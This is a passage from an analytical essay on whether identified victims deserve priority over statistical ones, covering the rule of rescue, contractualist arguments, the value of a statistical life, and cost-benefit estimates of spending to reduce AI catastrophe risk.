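| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Any survivors' descendants enjoy a near-perfect future | 77% | 67% |

All of these increases were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long-term consequences. The effect of the reminder supports this conclusion, because participants could have worked out most of its content themselves, though it may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The result for the near-perfect future is weaker evidence about people's ordinary views,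 since nobody can promise such a future.

Someone who counted only deaths would give the same answer as the majority gave to the plain description, so that answer isn't a failure to grasp large numbers either. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion and extinction would kill another 1.6 billion, so the difference between no catastrophe and the smaller one is four times the difference between the smaller one and extinction. Of 28 people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 24 agreed with Parfit without any prompt, but they were presumably already familiar with the argument about future generations.

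People who don't consider extinction uniquely bad may still want to prevent it. In Coleman and colleagues' first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on this and guessed that it spent 2%. But when a second group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Comparing issues reduced support for preventing the largest disaster, whereas comparison in the disease-treatment study had increased support for the larger group of victims. Voters with these views would probably accept more spending on extinction risks, but might not punish a government that spent the money on hospitals instead.

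### Making a distant risk feel close

If a lack of experience makes people neglect a risk, a convincing substitute for experience might help. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under a possible future. Users answer questions about their circumstances, and the system then writes a plausible beginning and offers short continuations as they type. The two experiments concerned cuts to American science funding (1,007 participants) and a cyberattack on satellites (894 participants), not AI risk.

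In the science experiment, participants wrote a personal story about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. One comparison group read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, and another used the system to write about something unrelated. Participants who wrote the personal story felt closer to the issue than those who read about the girl, by 0.36 standard deviations. In the satellite experiment, the personal story's advantage over an expert's story was 0.38 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen writer would feel closer to the issue than a randomly chosen reader about 60% of the time.

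Attitudes changed less reliably. Support for satellite security was 0.54 standard deviations higher than among people who read the expert's story, but support for science funding was only 0.16 higher. Support for science funding was 0.10 higher than among people who wrote about something unrelated, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive, though they also measured attitudes differently in the two experiments. Extinction would be harder to turn into a personal story than a day without satellite navigation, because there would be no aftermath for the writer to describe.

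In *From Ethics to Empathy*, Smith (2024) pooled 235 results on appeals for good causes. Appeals worked better when the cause was nearby or involved socially close people, but they seemed to work better when it was distant in time. This casts some doubt on the idea that people neglect catastrophes mainly because they lie in the future.

Campaigners can also avoid the problem by talking about other concerns about AI. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Each participant chose the most and least compelling of four messages, and did this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

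Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in the result because they want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, and two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, whose surveys support the paper's case for campaigning on jobs and children. They also take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. A bigger limitation is that the test measured only which messages people preferred, not whether anyone signed a petition or wrote to a politician. A message that came last could still have persuaded people. Each theme had three messages, so wording could also matter a lot, and one unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score.

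The result for weapons of mass destruction suggests that scale alone doesn't put people off. These weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people, but they have a well-known precedent in Hiroshima. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the influence of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, partly to the many viewers who could remember bombed cities from the Second World War.

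## Whether identified people have a stronger moral claim

The larger experiments suggest that donors treat identified and statistical victims about equally, but donors could be wrong to do so. Some philosophers hold that a person in immediate danger has a stronger claim to help than someone whose death will only show up in statistics. If so, a government could be right to save that person even if the money would save more people elsewhere. Others think this view treats a feeling as if it were a moral principle.

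### The rule of rescue

The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" in 1986, while writing about how health services assess new technology. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, a paper about the British agency that assesses treatments, quotes him: "Our moral response to the imminence of death demands that we rescue the doomed." People throw ropes to the drowning and send teams to search for the snowbound, and Jonsen saw artificial hearts and transplant teams as the medical equivalent. He thought the imperative had great moral significance, but worried that it was growing into a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational".

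Writers use the phrase "rule of rescue" for claims of very different strength. *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* quotes a weak version from the philosopher Dan Brock, who says only that people must save those in imminent danger if they can do so at reasonable cost or risk to themselves. His version doesn't settle what to do when the same money could save someone else. *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue* (Verweij, 2015) defines a stronger version, on which saving people in need here and now can justify great expense even when prevention would save many more lives. Anyone who prefers the $10 million rescue to the screening scheme needs the stronger version.

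In *The rule of rescue*, McKie and Richardson (2003) found some utilitarian support for the rule, because rescues reassure people that they live in a community that values life. But they also thought that fairness forbids discriminating on irrelevant grounds, and that being identifiable seemed to be one. In 2001, the Oxford medical ethicist Tony Hope considered and rejected six reasons for giving identifiable patients priority, and concluded that health authorities should not use the rule to allocate money.

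*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* (Sinclair, 2021) gives an example that shows why identity alone seems a poor reason to favour someone. In Britain, a hospital consultant can ask a panel to fund treatment for a patient who doesn't fit the standard rules. Suppose a panel meets one patient and approves her drug. A week later, officials publish general rules that deny the drug to a man with an identical condition. If the only reason they can give him is that they had met her and not him, they have treated him unfairly.

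Defenders of priority therefore usually look for something else that identified victims have and statistical victims lack.

### Justifying a policy to each person

The philosopher Johann Frick found it in contractualism, the view, developed by T. M. Scanlon, that an act is right only if one can justify it to every person it affects. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's argument before attacking it. It has four premises:

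1. A policy must be justifiable to each person on that person's own behalf.
2. Nobody may add different people's complaints together. If a doctor can either save Ann's life or cure any number of strangers' headaches, she must save Ann.
3. Where there is risk, a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A 1% risk of death gives someone a complaint one hundredth as strong as certain death would.
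4. An identified victim usually faces near-certain death, while each potential statistical victim faces a small risk.

The identified victim then has the strongest single complaint, and the government should save her.

Most of the dispute is about the premise on risk. Ex ante views judge people's complaints by their prospects. Scanlon originally judged complaints ex post, by the harm people end up suffering, but he later changed his mind and credited Frick. To show why prospects matter, Frick imagined a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

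Judged ex post, the paralysing vaccine is better, because the other one will almost certainly kill at least one child, whose complaint is stronger than anybody's complaint about a paralysed leg. But a guardian who cares about only one of the children would choose the riskier vaccine, and so would the other 999,999 guardians. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Whatever happens afterwards, the doctor can truthfully tell each family that the choice was in their own child's interest when it was made.

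The doctor couldn't say this if the vaccine were certain to fail in 1,000 particular children whose genes she had already tested. Those children could object to certain death, so she should choose the paralysing vaccine instead. Frick thinks this captures a real moral difference between knowing that someone will die and knowing that a particular person will die.

Frick applied the same reasoning to a mining accident. Jones is trapped, and the money for his rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. The safety work would prevent two deaths on average. Yet if the choice were between saving Jones from certain death and cutting one miner's risk by two percentage points, anyone would save Jones. Frick thinks the other 99 miners make no difference, because each has the same small complaint and we may not add these complaints together.

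If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would prevent 20 deaths on average, but the theory would still favour Jones. Frick admits that the theory "goes too far" in such cases. He would let other moral principles override it at some number of expected deaths, which might be more or fewer than 20.

### Objections to judging by prospects

Rüger's main objection is that the theory permits what contractualists set out to forbid. In one case, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 made of heavy glass, permanently disfiguring the people inside but leaving them with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her, because no disfigured hostage would have as strong a complaint as hers.

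If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Each hostage's prospects are then worth 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, if the villain shoots at the weak box, and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The theory now implies that you should let him kill the person in the weak box to spare 25 people a much smaller injury, even though the injuries are the same as before and only what you can see has changed. Frick could accept this result, but many people drawn to contractualism would find it hard to defend.

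Żuradzki raises a related objection about the cost of information. Suppose a vaccine fails only in children with a rare gene. Under the theory, the doctor may use the vaccine if a test for the gene is very expensive, but not if the test is cheap, because she could then easily find out who would die. Making the test cheaper would therefore change what the doctor owes the children, though the same children would die. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* tries to avoid this dependence on knowledge by discounting complaints only for objective risk, meaning chance in the world rather than the decision-maker's ignorance.

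Contractualists could go back to judging ex post, but that undermines the rule of rescue. Verweij points out that someone who dies for lack of prevention has the same complaint as a patient who dies for lack of treatment. Scanlon let numbers decide between equally strong complaints, and prevention saves more people. Otsuka (2006), in *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals*, finds even the duty to save the greater number "surprisingly difficult" to support in theory. But choosing the ex ante view just to favor rescue would beg the question.

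An independent reason to avoid the ex post view is that it seems to ban much of ordinary life. A falling aircraft will eventually kill somebody on the ground, and that person's complaint is far stronger than any traveller's complaint about staying at home. But Verweij replies that contractualists can't easily use this reason, because if they call a ban on flying unreasonable, they let many small burdens outweigh one death, which they have said nobody may do.

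Rüger thinks ex post contractualists can also take likelihood into account. In the mining case, the chance that the safety work would prevent at least two deaths is only about 60%, so ex post contractualists may not have to abandon Jones. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a mixed view that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they face.

Rüger makes a narrower point that matters most for catastrophic risk. Even if Frick's argument works, it favours Jones because he is almost certain to die, not because anyone knows who he is. Under that argument, knowing the names of a hundred miners who each face a 3% risk gives them no priority.

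### Spreading risk fairly

Norman Daniels at first thought that the preference for identified victims had no moral force, but came to believe that reasonable people could disagree about it (*Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, 2012). His argument relies directly on the concentration of risk. Żuradzki illustrates the argument with five women in danger. Without help, Alice will die, and so will one of her four friends, though nobody knows which. A rescuer can save either Alice or whichever friend would have died, so one of the five dies either way.

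Before the rescuer acts, Alice is certain to die, while each friend has a 75% chance of surviving. If chances of survival should be distributed fairly, the rescuer has a reason to help Alice because she has the smallest chance. This reason becomes stronger as the other risk is spread over more people, for example 100 friends who each face a 1% risk.

Żuradzki quotes Hare's objection, in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012), that the good is living, not having had a chance to live. Someone who dies is not much better off for having had good odds. Żuradzki adds a case in which fairness favours the anonymous victim. Five men will die unless a rescuer acts, and he can save either Anthony or one of the other four, without knowing which. Saving Anthony gives him a 100% chance of survival and the others none. The alternative spreads the chances more widely, giving each of the other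 four 25%. If what matters is sharing chances fairly, the rescuer should choose the alternative, even though Anthony is the only survivor he could identify in advance.

Jenni and Loewenstein had a more practical worry about concentration, that the size of an at-risk group depends on how someone chooses to describe it. Sinclair answers that the risk figure isn't arbitrary if officials use everything they know about each person. Suppose 10,000 of 50,000 people carry a gene that gives them a 10% risk of dying. If officials know who the carriers are, they should put those people's risk at 10%. If nobody knows about the gene, everyone's risk is 2%.

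Sinclair thinks people at high risk of dying young have a stronger claim because they would otherwise get less life than everyone else. Another philosopher, Bettina Schöne-Seifert, objected that this kind of priority seems to imply that a health service should wait until people are visibly dying before treating them, even when screening would have saved them earlier, more cheaply and with less suffering. Sinclair replies that the people screening would find already have the stronger claim, because they are at high risk even if they don't know it. On this account, being identified is an imperfect sign of a person's risk.

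Sinclair admits that this can't explain why people would also dig for elderly miners. He suggests that a sudden death underground is especially bad because it leaves no time to settle one's affairs and say goodbye.

### When nobody in particular would have died

Hare offers a different reason to prefer Alice, which applies only to statistical people in Żuradzki's strict sense. Suppose there is no fact about which of Alice's four friends would have died. Then helping them doesn't save any one of them, but it gives each a moderate benefit by raising their chance of survival from 75% to 100%. Hare thinks that, other things equal, a rescuer should give one person a great benefit rather than give four people a moderate benefit each. He describes his paper as being about whether people who don't give to charity can console themselves with the thought that no particular person is worse off.

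However, Hare confines this preference for identified people to cases where the numbers are equal. If a rescuer could save either one identified person or two statistical people, he thinks the duty to the two is stronger, so his view would hardly ever change a public budget. Żuradzki also finds the distinction between identified and statistical people arbitrary, since it would make a doctor's duty depend on whether a vaccine fails because of a child's genes or through a truly indeterminate process.

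### Solidarity

Verweij thinks the best defence of rescue is about communities, not individual claims. When 33 Chilean miners were trapped in 2010, the rescue took 69 days and cost between $10 million and $20 million, or roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per man. Verweij asks what the government should have done if only three had been trapped. The same total would have been $3.3 million to $6.7 million per man, and better safety in other mines might have saved more people. He still thinks it would be hard to justify calling off the search.

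His reason is that people sometimes experience a threat to a few members of a community as a threat to all of them. By sharing the cost and danger of the rescue, the villagers give meaning to living together and show the miners' families that they aren't alone. A government that stopped digging and spent the money on better tunnel supports might save more lives, but it would damage this solidarity, which the villagers and perhaps the whole country value for its own sake.

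The number of lives still matters in this argument, since Verweij says it would be unreasonable to spend everything on rescue and ignore the lives that prevention could save. But solidarity can be unfair, because it depends on whether people regard the victim as one of their own, and they may care more about someone popular, attractive or well connected. The smaller offers that Russian children received from American participants in Majumder and colleagues' experiment show how this could happen. Verweij accepts solidarity as a reason to dig out miners, but rejects it as a way to divide a health budget, because officials have to be fair to patients with less public appeal.

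### Deciding as if one knew

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the idea that a policy is justified whenever it gives everyone the best prospects. In their example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can give both boys one of two medicines. The first would leave each boy with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second would completely restore one boy's sight and leave the other's severely impaired, worth 0.65, with each boy equally likely to be the one who recovers.

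The gamble is worth 0.825 to each boy, so a guardian acting for either would take it. But suppose Teresa cares enough about the worse-off child that she would choose the equal medicine if she knew which boy would lose, whether it was Bill or Adam. She then knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that it would be irrational to choose anything else. The guardians prefer the gamble only because they don't know whose child will lose.

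The principle applies to Alice and her friends as long as there is a fact about which friend would die. Suppose that, on learning that friend's name, a rescuer would regard her life as equal to Alice's, whichever friend it was. Then he should regard the two rescues as equally good now. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for the view that chances matter to fairness. Someone who holds this view can count "had a fair chance" as part of each outcome, and might then still prefer to rescue Alice.

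Hare's *Should We Wish Well to All?* takes the other side and criticises theories that sometimes forbid doing what is best for everyone in expectation. It seems odd to tell two frightened families that you refused the treatment they both wanted for the sake of whichever boy would have been unlucky. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the families' wishes rested on poor information, and that the medicine was Teresa's to give.

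In "The Rights of Statistical People" (2000), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling questioned why regulators may weigh the deaths of unidentified people against costs when the law would not let a company knowingly kill a particular person because sparing her would cost too much.

### One person at 90%, eight billion at 1%

Suppose a government can remove only one of two dangers. One person faces a 90% risk of death, and each of eight billion other people faces a 1% risk. The one person's ex ante complaint is 90 times as strong as anyone else's. But helping her would save 0.9 lives on average, and helping the others would save 80 million.

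The theories disagree about whom to help, and some of their answers depend on whether the eight billion people face separate risks, as with an illness, or a shared risk of one event that would kill them all.

| Approach | Separate 1% risks | One event that kills everyone or no one |
|---|---|---|
| Counting expected deaths | Help the eight billion | Help the eight billion |
| Ex ante contractualism alone | Help the one | Help the one |
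| Ex post contractualism, ignoring likelihood | Help the eight billion | Help the eight billion |
| Ex post contractualism, weighing likelihood | Help the eight billion | Perhaps help the one |
| Fair spreading of risk | Some reason to help the one | Some reason to help the one |
| Deciding as with full information | Help the eight billion | No answer |

Ex ante contractualism would give the same answer if eight trillion people were at risk, because only the strongest single complaint counts. Frick would presumably reject this, given what he says about 1,000 miners, but he would have to appeal to the total loss of life, which is not a contractualist reason. Rüger complains that a theory adds little if its defenders turn to utilitarianism whenever they dislike its answer. Still, Frick's concession means that hardly anyone in this debate would save the one person here. Daniels's argument supports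 giving her some priority but doesn't establish how much, and that priority would have to be enormous to outweigh 80 million deaths.

The right-hand column is harder. If the risks are separate, about 80 million of the eight billion will almost certainly die without help, so someone with full information would help them. If there is one event, someone with full information would usually help the one person. If the two dangers are unrelated, there is an 89% chance that she would die without help and that the catastrophe would not happen even if nothing were done to prevent it. But there is also a 1% chance that helping her would be a mistake that led to eight billion deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their principle gives no guidance when different facts would favour different choices, and they explicitly exclude cases where everyone's fate is perfectly correlated. The version of ex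 post contractualism that Rüger prefers has a similar problem with likelihood. There is a 99% chance that none of the eight billion would ever have a complaint, and he does not say how to weigh a small chance of very many complaints against a large chance of one.

Real choices are less favourable to the eight billion, since no government can buy the complete removal of a 1% risk of extinction. A programme that cut the risk from 1% to 0.99% would still save 800,000 lives on average, but it would lower each person's chance of dying by only 1 in 10,000. The one person's complaint would then be 9,000 times as strong as anyone else's, so a strict ex ante contractualist would be even less likely to fund the programme. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* similarly argues that contractualists should favour giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, over funding work on existential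 risk.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because a bed net also protects someone who would probably have survived without it. A strict ex ante contractualist should therefore favor treating a patient who is about to die over providing bed nets. The theory also gives little support to spending money on many present AI harms instead of on catastrophic risk. An applicant whom biased software is slightly more likely to reject has only a small ex ante complaint, about something much less serious than death.

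### The victims of an extinction

Everyone now alive is a potential victim of human extinction, and a complete census could list them all. Nobody knows whether extinction will kill them, which is a different kind of uncertainty from not knowing which worker a construction project will kill.

Human extinction would kill everyone alive, so arguments that depend on identity give no reason to rank preventing it below helping identified people. A minister who thinks she owes more to people she can name can name every one of the victims, and there would be a fact about who died. The arguments from identity would apply again to a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world, because most of its victims would be anonymous beforehand. They would also apply to people not yet born, whose claims raise further questions about how to value the future.

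Arguments from concentration still apply, because a 1% risk is much smaller than a 90% risk. But they count against preventing extinction only when the money could help someone in greater danger. When the alternative is to spare everyone a small burden, they favor preventing extinction. On the scale where full health is worth 10 and death 0, a 1% risk of death is an expected loss of 0.1 for a healthy person. If removing the risk meant waiting longer for better software, and the wait were a loss of 0.05 for each person, every guardian would accept it, just as every guardian chose the riskier vaccine. The strongest complaint against waiting might come from someone with a fatal illness that faster AI research would have cured.

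Solidarity may even favour prevention, because no community would survive human extinction. By contrast, Verweij admits that when one miner is trapped, the threat to his village is partly symbolic, since the village will survive his death. But people have to feel that they share a threat before it can move them to share the burden, and Verweij thinks they feel this much more readily when the threat is acute and concerns people they can identify.

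### Laws passed after a death

When a teenager dies and a family blames a chatbot, legislators may feel a duty to act for that child. That duty can't come from the rule of rescue, which concerns identified people who can still be saved. The child has died, and the future users whom a new law protects are statistical victims.

Verweij makes a similar point about health budgets. Suppose a government sets money aside for expensive life-saving treatment over the coming year. Many of the patients who will need it are still healthy when the government decides, so their ex ante claims are no stronger than those of people whom prevention would protect, even if the money is called a rescue fund. Similarly, a law could require a company to alert someone when a user seems about to attempt suicide. The legislators who wrote it would be engaged in prevention, even though the person responding to an alert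 would be carrying out a rescue.

They may still have excellent reasons to pass it. The law might save many lives cheaply, or stop companies from profiting by endangering children. Its supporters could also argue that the risk is concentrated on a few people. If some users are already suicidal and a chatbot greatly increases their danger, then on Sinclair's view they have a strong claim to protection even though nobody has identified them. But supporters would have to show how large that danger is and how far the law would reduce it, just as anyone asking for money to prevent an AI catastrophe has to do for their own proposal. The child's death is evidence that the danger is real, but it does not give the next child a stronger claim than other people who face an equal risk of death.

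## What a statistical life is worth, and what follows for AI catastrophe

American regulators routinely add up small risks to many people, though philosophers dispute whether anyone may do so. The regulators convert expected deaths into money, using the value of a statistical life, and compare the total with what a rule would cost. Economists who apply the same method to human extinction get enormous sums, and some conclude that governments spend far too little on preventing an AI catastrophe. That conclusion depends heavily on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

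### Where $10 million comes from

In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the measure with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million. The same figure comes from dividing what one person would pay by the reduction in risk:

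$100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10,000,000

Economists estimate such sums from surveys or from behaviour, such as how much extra pay people want for dangerous work. If workers need at least an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death, they are trading money for risk at $10 million per death. The figure that American agencies use has risen. The US Department of Transportation's current value, in *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), is $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

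The EPA recommends one central value of a statistical life, whatever the age or income of the people at risk. The value is meant for comparing programmes that each lower many people's risk a little. The EPA warns that it isn't what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, so it can't show how much a government should spend on rescuing a trapped miner.

### Uneven prices for a year of life

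If governments followed this measure consistently, they would stop funding safety programmes at roughly the same cost per life everywhere. Tengs and colleagues at Harvard (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, gathered published estimates for 587 American interventions and found that costs varied widely. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

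Tammy Tengs gave examples in a 1997 report for NCPA, an American think tank. Screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, heart transplants cost $158,000, and controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. National figures were available for 185 of the measures, which together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Tengs and her colleague John Graham calculated that the same money could have saved 1.23 million years if the most cost-effective measures had been funded first. The difference, which Graham described as "statistical murder", amounted to about 60,200 lives a year.

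Lisa Heinzerling, the legal scholar who had questioned the pricing of statistical deaths, thought this number was badly inflated. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), she found that EPA had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. No agency had even proposed the most expensive measure in the larger study, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Yet Tengs said that the calculation had assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. At least 59 of the 79 unimplemented environmental measures must therefore have counted as partly in force. Nobody was spending money on those measures, so there was none to redirect toward saving lives.

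Tengs replied that experts the team had interviewed said some of these controls might have been in use without a regulation. Heinzerling thought it implausible that companies would voluntarily adopt such expensive controls. She also objected that the calculation counted only lives saved and ignored other benefits, such as less illness and cleaner rivers. Tengs and Graham hadn't published which measures they treated as implemented, so it is hard to say how much lower the 60,200 figure should be.

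The unevenness is easier to believe than the total, but it doesn't show a general preference for identified victims. Such a preference could explain spending far more per year of life on heart patients than on newborn screening, but not the phosphorus rule, which was fully in force and protected people nobody could have named. In at least some cases, American regulators were willing to spend much more on statistical victims than the value of a statistical life would justify.

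### A 1% risk to everyone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies this measure to AI. If a life is worth $10 million and the risk of death is 1%, a person would pay $100,000, the product of the two, to remove the risk. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so the country would give up more than a year's output. If the danger arrives within 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP each year, provided the money could remove the whole risk.

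Jones supports this with a comparison to Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to avoid it, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

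He admits the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve* estimated that distancing cost an average of $5.85 million per life saved, well below $10 million. But Covid mainly killed older people, and another study that gave less value to shorter remaining lives put the benefit at only $4.51 million per life. Extinction would kill people of every age, so this correction matters less for AI. A bigger difference is that people cut back during the pandemic after the disease had begun killing others around them, whereas an AI catastrophe would give no such warning if it came as a single event.

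### Jones's model

The $100,000 is what people would pay for complete safety, which may not be for sale. Jones therefore built a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk for a period of *T* years. At the end of the period there is a single chance that AI kills everyone:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could remove, *x* is spending, and α is how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and half of it is removable, so even unlimited spending would leave a risk of 0.5%. To set α, Jones assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a fraction ξ of the removable risk, with ξ also equal to one half. The period lasts ten years.

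The person should keep spending until the last dollar buys a reduction in risk worth no more than the consumption it replaces. Jones lowers the $10 million to $7.5 million because a typical American will have fewer years left to live by the end of the ten years. After a small discount for the delay, the remaining life is worth about 120 times a year's consumption. If the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it, removing that half is worth 0.005 × 120, or 0.6 of a year's consumption. Solving the model exactly, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

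Spending nothing is best if

ξ × *T* × willingness to pay < 1

In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 0.6 if spending is a fifth as effective, and to 0.3 if the risk is only 0.1%. In the model, the first dollar removes more risk than any later one, so if it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either.

Jones is unsure of the right inputs, so he ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input from a range in which every value was equally likely: 0% to 2% for the risk, 0 to 1 for the removable share, 0 to 0.99 for ξ, $5 million to $15 million for the value of a life, and 5 to 20 years for the period. He repeated the exercise with some concern for future people, and again with a risk of up to 10%.

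| Simulations | Average best share of GDP | Runs where spending nothing is best | Runs where at least 1% of GDP is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Adding future people equal in number to the present population | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Present people only, risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Jones concludes that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States this is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school. In more than 98% of the runs in the first set of simulations, the optimal spending is either zero or at least 1% of GDP. The 33.1% reflects the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that spending would be wasted. A government has to set one budget without knowing which run describes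 the real world.

### A problem with the baseline

Jones's baseline figures seem to imply that, on an ordinary cost-benefit test, the best amount to spend is zero, not 15.8% of GDP. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is half of the removable risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The first dollars reduce risk more than the average dollar does, but each still buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety.

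The discrepancy appears to come from the length of the period. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but seems to count the yearly spending only once, although people would pay it in each of the ten years. Counting all ten payments would remove *T* from the condition for spending nothing. The left side would then be 0.3 in the baseline instead of 3, and many more simulations would result in zero spending. The summary of the chapter that Jones later published repeats the 1% conclusion.

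That conclusion could still be right, and a break-even calculation can test it without the model. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. At $10 million a life, ignoring discounting, the programme would break even if it lowered each person's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1% risk. With Jones's baseline effectiveness it would remove only 0.033 points, so the spending would have to be about two and a half times as effective as he assumes. Someone who puts the whole risk below 0.085% should reject the programme however well it works, unless they also count future people or foreigners.

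### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

The philosophers Shulman and Thornley make a more modest proposal that is easier to defend in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the risks over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. Since such a disaster would kill at least five of every nine people, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

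They then propose a set of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the measures to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A reduction of 0.1 points in the chance of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
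2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation was using, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefits come after ten years, discounting them at 7% a year reduces their value to $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs even with Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures. With the figures they think are more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. They count no benefits to people in other countries.

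The weak step is the estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about our own. They find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of these worlds. This judgment may be reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the measures work. $400 billion is about 1.3% of a year's GDP, and with Jones's baseline effectiveness, spending that much would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's estimate is more than 20 times as high, though they spread the money over three dangers and choose the measures they think most promising.

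Their calculation is also less about AI than it seems. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemics. The case for spending on pandemics doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented, because pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have come about once a century and planners can start from that frequency. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

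AI has no such record, but the AI portion is also cheap. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. It is much more plausible that a well-chosen $10 billion would do this than that $310 billion a year would remove a twelfth of the danger. Shulman and Thornley put existing spending on AI catastrophe at under $100 million a year, so Jones's 1% would increase it more than 3,000-fold, and the most useful projects would presumably get money first.

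### Guesses and large risks

Both arguments multiply a value that economists have studied for decades by probabilities that nobody can check. Shulman and Thornley note that machine learning researchers' forecasts changed implausibly when an earlier survey's questions were reworded slightly. In his paper, Jones illustrated the case for spending 1.8% of GDP by assuming that the risk was 1% and that raising spending by 1% would cut the risk by 0.01% of its size. In slides from July 2025, he reached the same 1.8% by assuming a risk of 0.1% and spending that was ten times as effective. The slides list the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending as open questions.

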